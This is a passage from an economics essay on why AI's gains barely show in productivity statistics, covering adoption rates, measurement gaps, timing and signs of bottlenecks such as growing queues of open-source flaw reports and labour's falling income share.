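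Bun's developers also owned the code and could accept the result themselves. When Anthropic's reviewers report an open-source flaw, the report usually goes to a maintainer who did not ask for it, and users then have to install the update. The contrast could therefore be explained by how few people had to consent to the port or by how easy its results were to check. The two cases differ in both ways, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations. A company that uses AI to fix its own software would be a better test, since it controls the code but still has to check each patch. The public ledger omits those fixes.

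The port is also a favourable example, because people write about their successes more often than their failures. It probably added little to GDP directly, since Bun's users got a program that does much the same thing as before.

### Other reasons for weak totals

Limited use may explain most of the missing gain. If people use AI in 5 percent of all working hours and get 20 percent more done in those hours, output would rise by 1 percent, or about 0.3 points a year spread over three years. BLS revised its estimate of productivity growth over the latest year by the same amount, from 2.1 percent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent. A gain of that size could easily exist without being detectable in the productivity figures.

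AI is also a small part of the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, estimate that AI software, AI features in older software and AI agents brought in about $206 billion in revenue worldwide in 2025, roughly 0.2 percent of world GDP. Even if users got value worth five times what they paid, that value would be under 1 percent of world GDP.

Some of the gain may be missing from the statistics. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, statisticians usually record the payment as a running cost, like electricity, rather than as investment. Official price indexes also miss much of the improvement in AI services. In some services, statisticians estimate output by dividing revenue by a price index. If AI halves the price of reviewing a contract and the index misses the change, the same review counts as half as much output. But statisticians have always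 missed some improvements in quality, so this explains a weak pickup in measured output only if they now miss more than they used to.

Finally, it may be too early to tell. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a period of fast productivity growth. At the end of 2025, that probability was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on TFP. Output per hour also pulled ahead of TFP from mid-1996, and the same model, given only data up to 1997, would not have shown with confidence that the internet boom had begun. So weak TFP is compatible with a coming boom, but it does not make one likely.

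### How to recognise a bottleneck

If AI's gains are stuck behind a scarce step, several measures should show it.

| Measure | What a bottleneck would cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Price or pay for the scarce step | It rises faster than other prices or pay | Memory chips for data centres have become much more expensive; average hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation in the latest year |
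| Queues in front of the scarce step | They grow as earlier steps speed up | Unfixed flaw reports in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2,096 to 4,866 in two months |
| Cost share of what AI does | It falls as AI gets cheaper | Software's share of US income has risen since 2017, mostly within the software industry |

The cost share is the measure most closely tied to the theory, because an elasticity of substitution below 1 implies that an input's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper. Bontadini and colleagues estimated these elasticities for nine industries in 12 countries and found all of them below 1, but their data end in 2019. When they simulated a 10 percent annual fall in the price of computing and software, the cost share of those inputs shrank to zero within 30 years and labour's share rose.

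Labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Software's share has risen so far, perhaps because companies are still building AI and giving it new tasks. If human work in general were the scarce step, workers should be collecting a larger share. Chips and data centres may be scarcer than people at the moment, or labour's share may be falling for reasons that have little to do with AI.

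Averages can also hide a shortage of particular skills. A better test would compare the pay of people who check and approve work, such as senior engineers, with the pay of people who produce first drafts. Even that would miss some bottlenecks, because the scarce step often has no price. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and warehouses pay little for the hours that trucks spend waiting. The queue can then keep growing without any price rising, and nobody earns more by shortening it.
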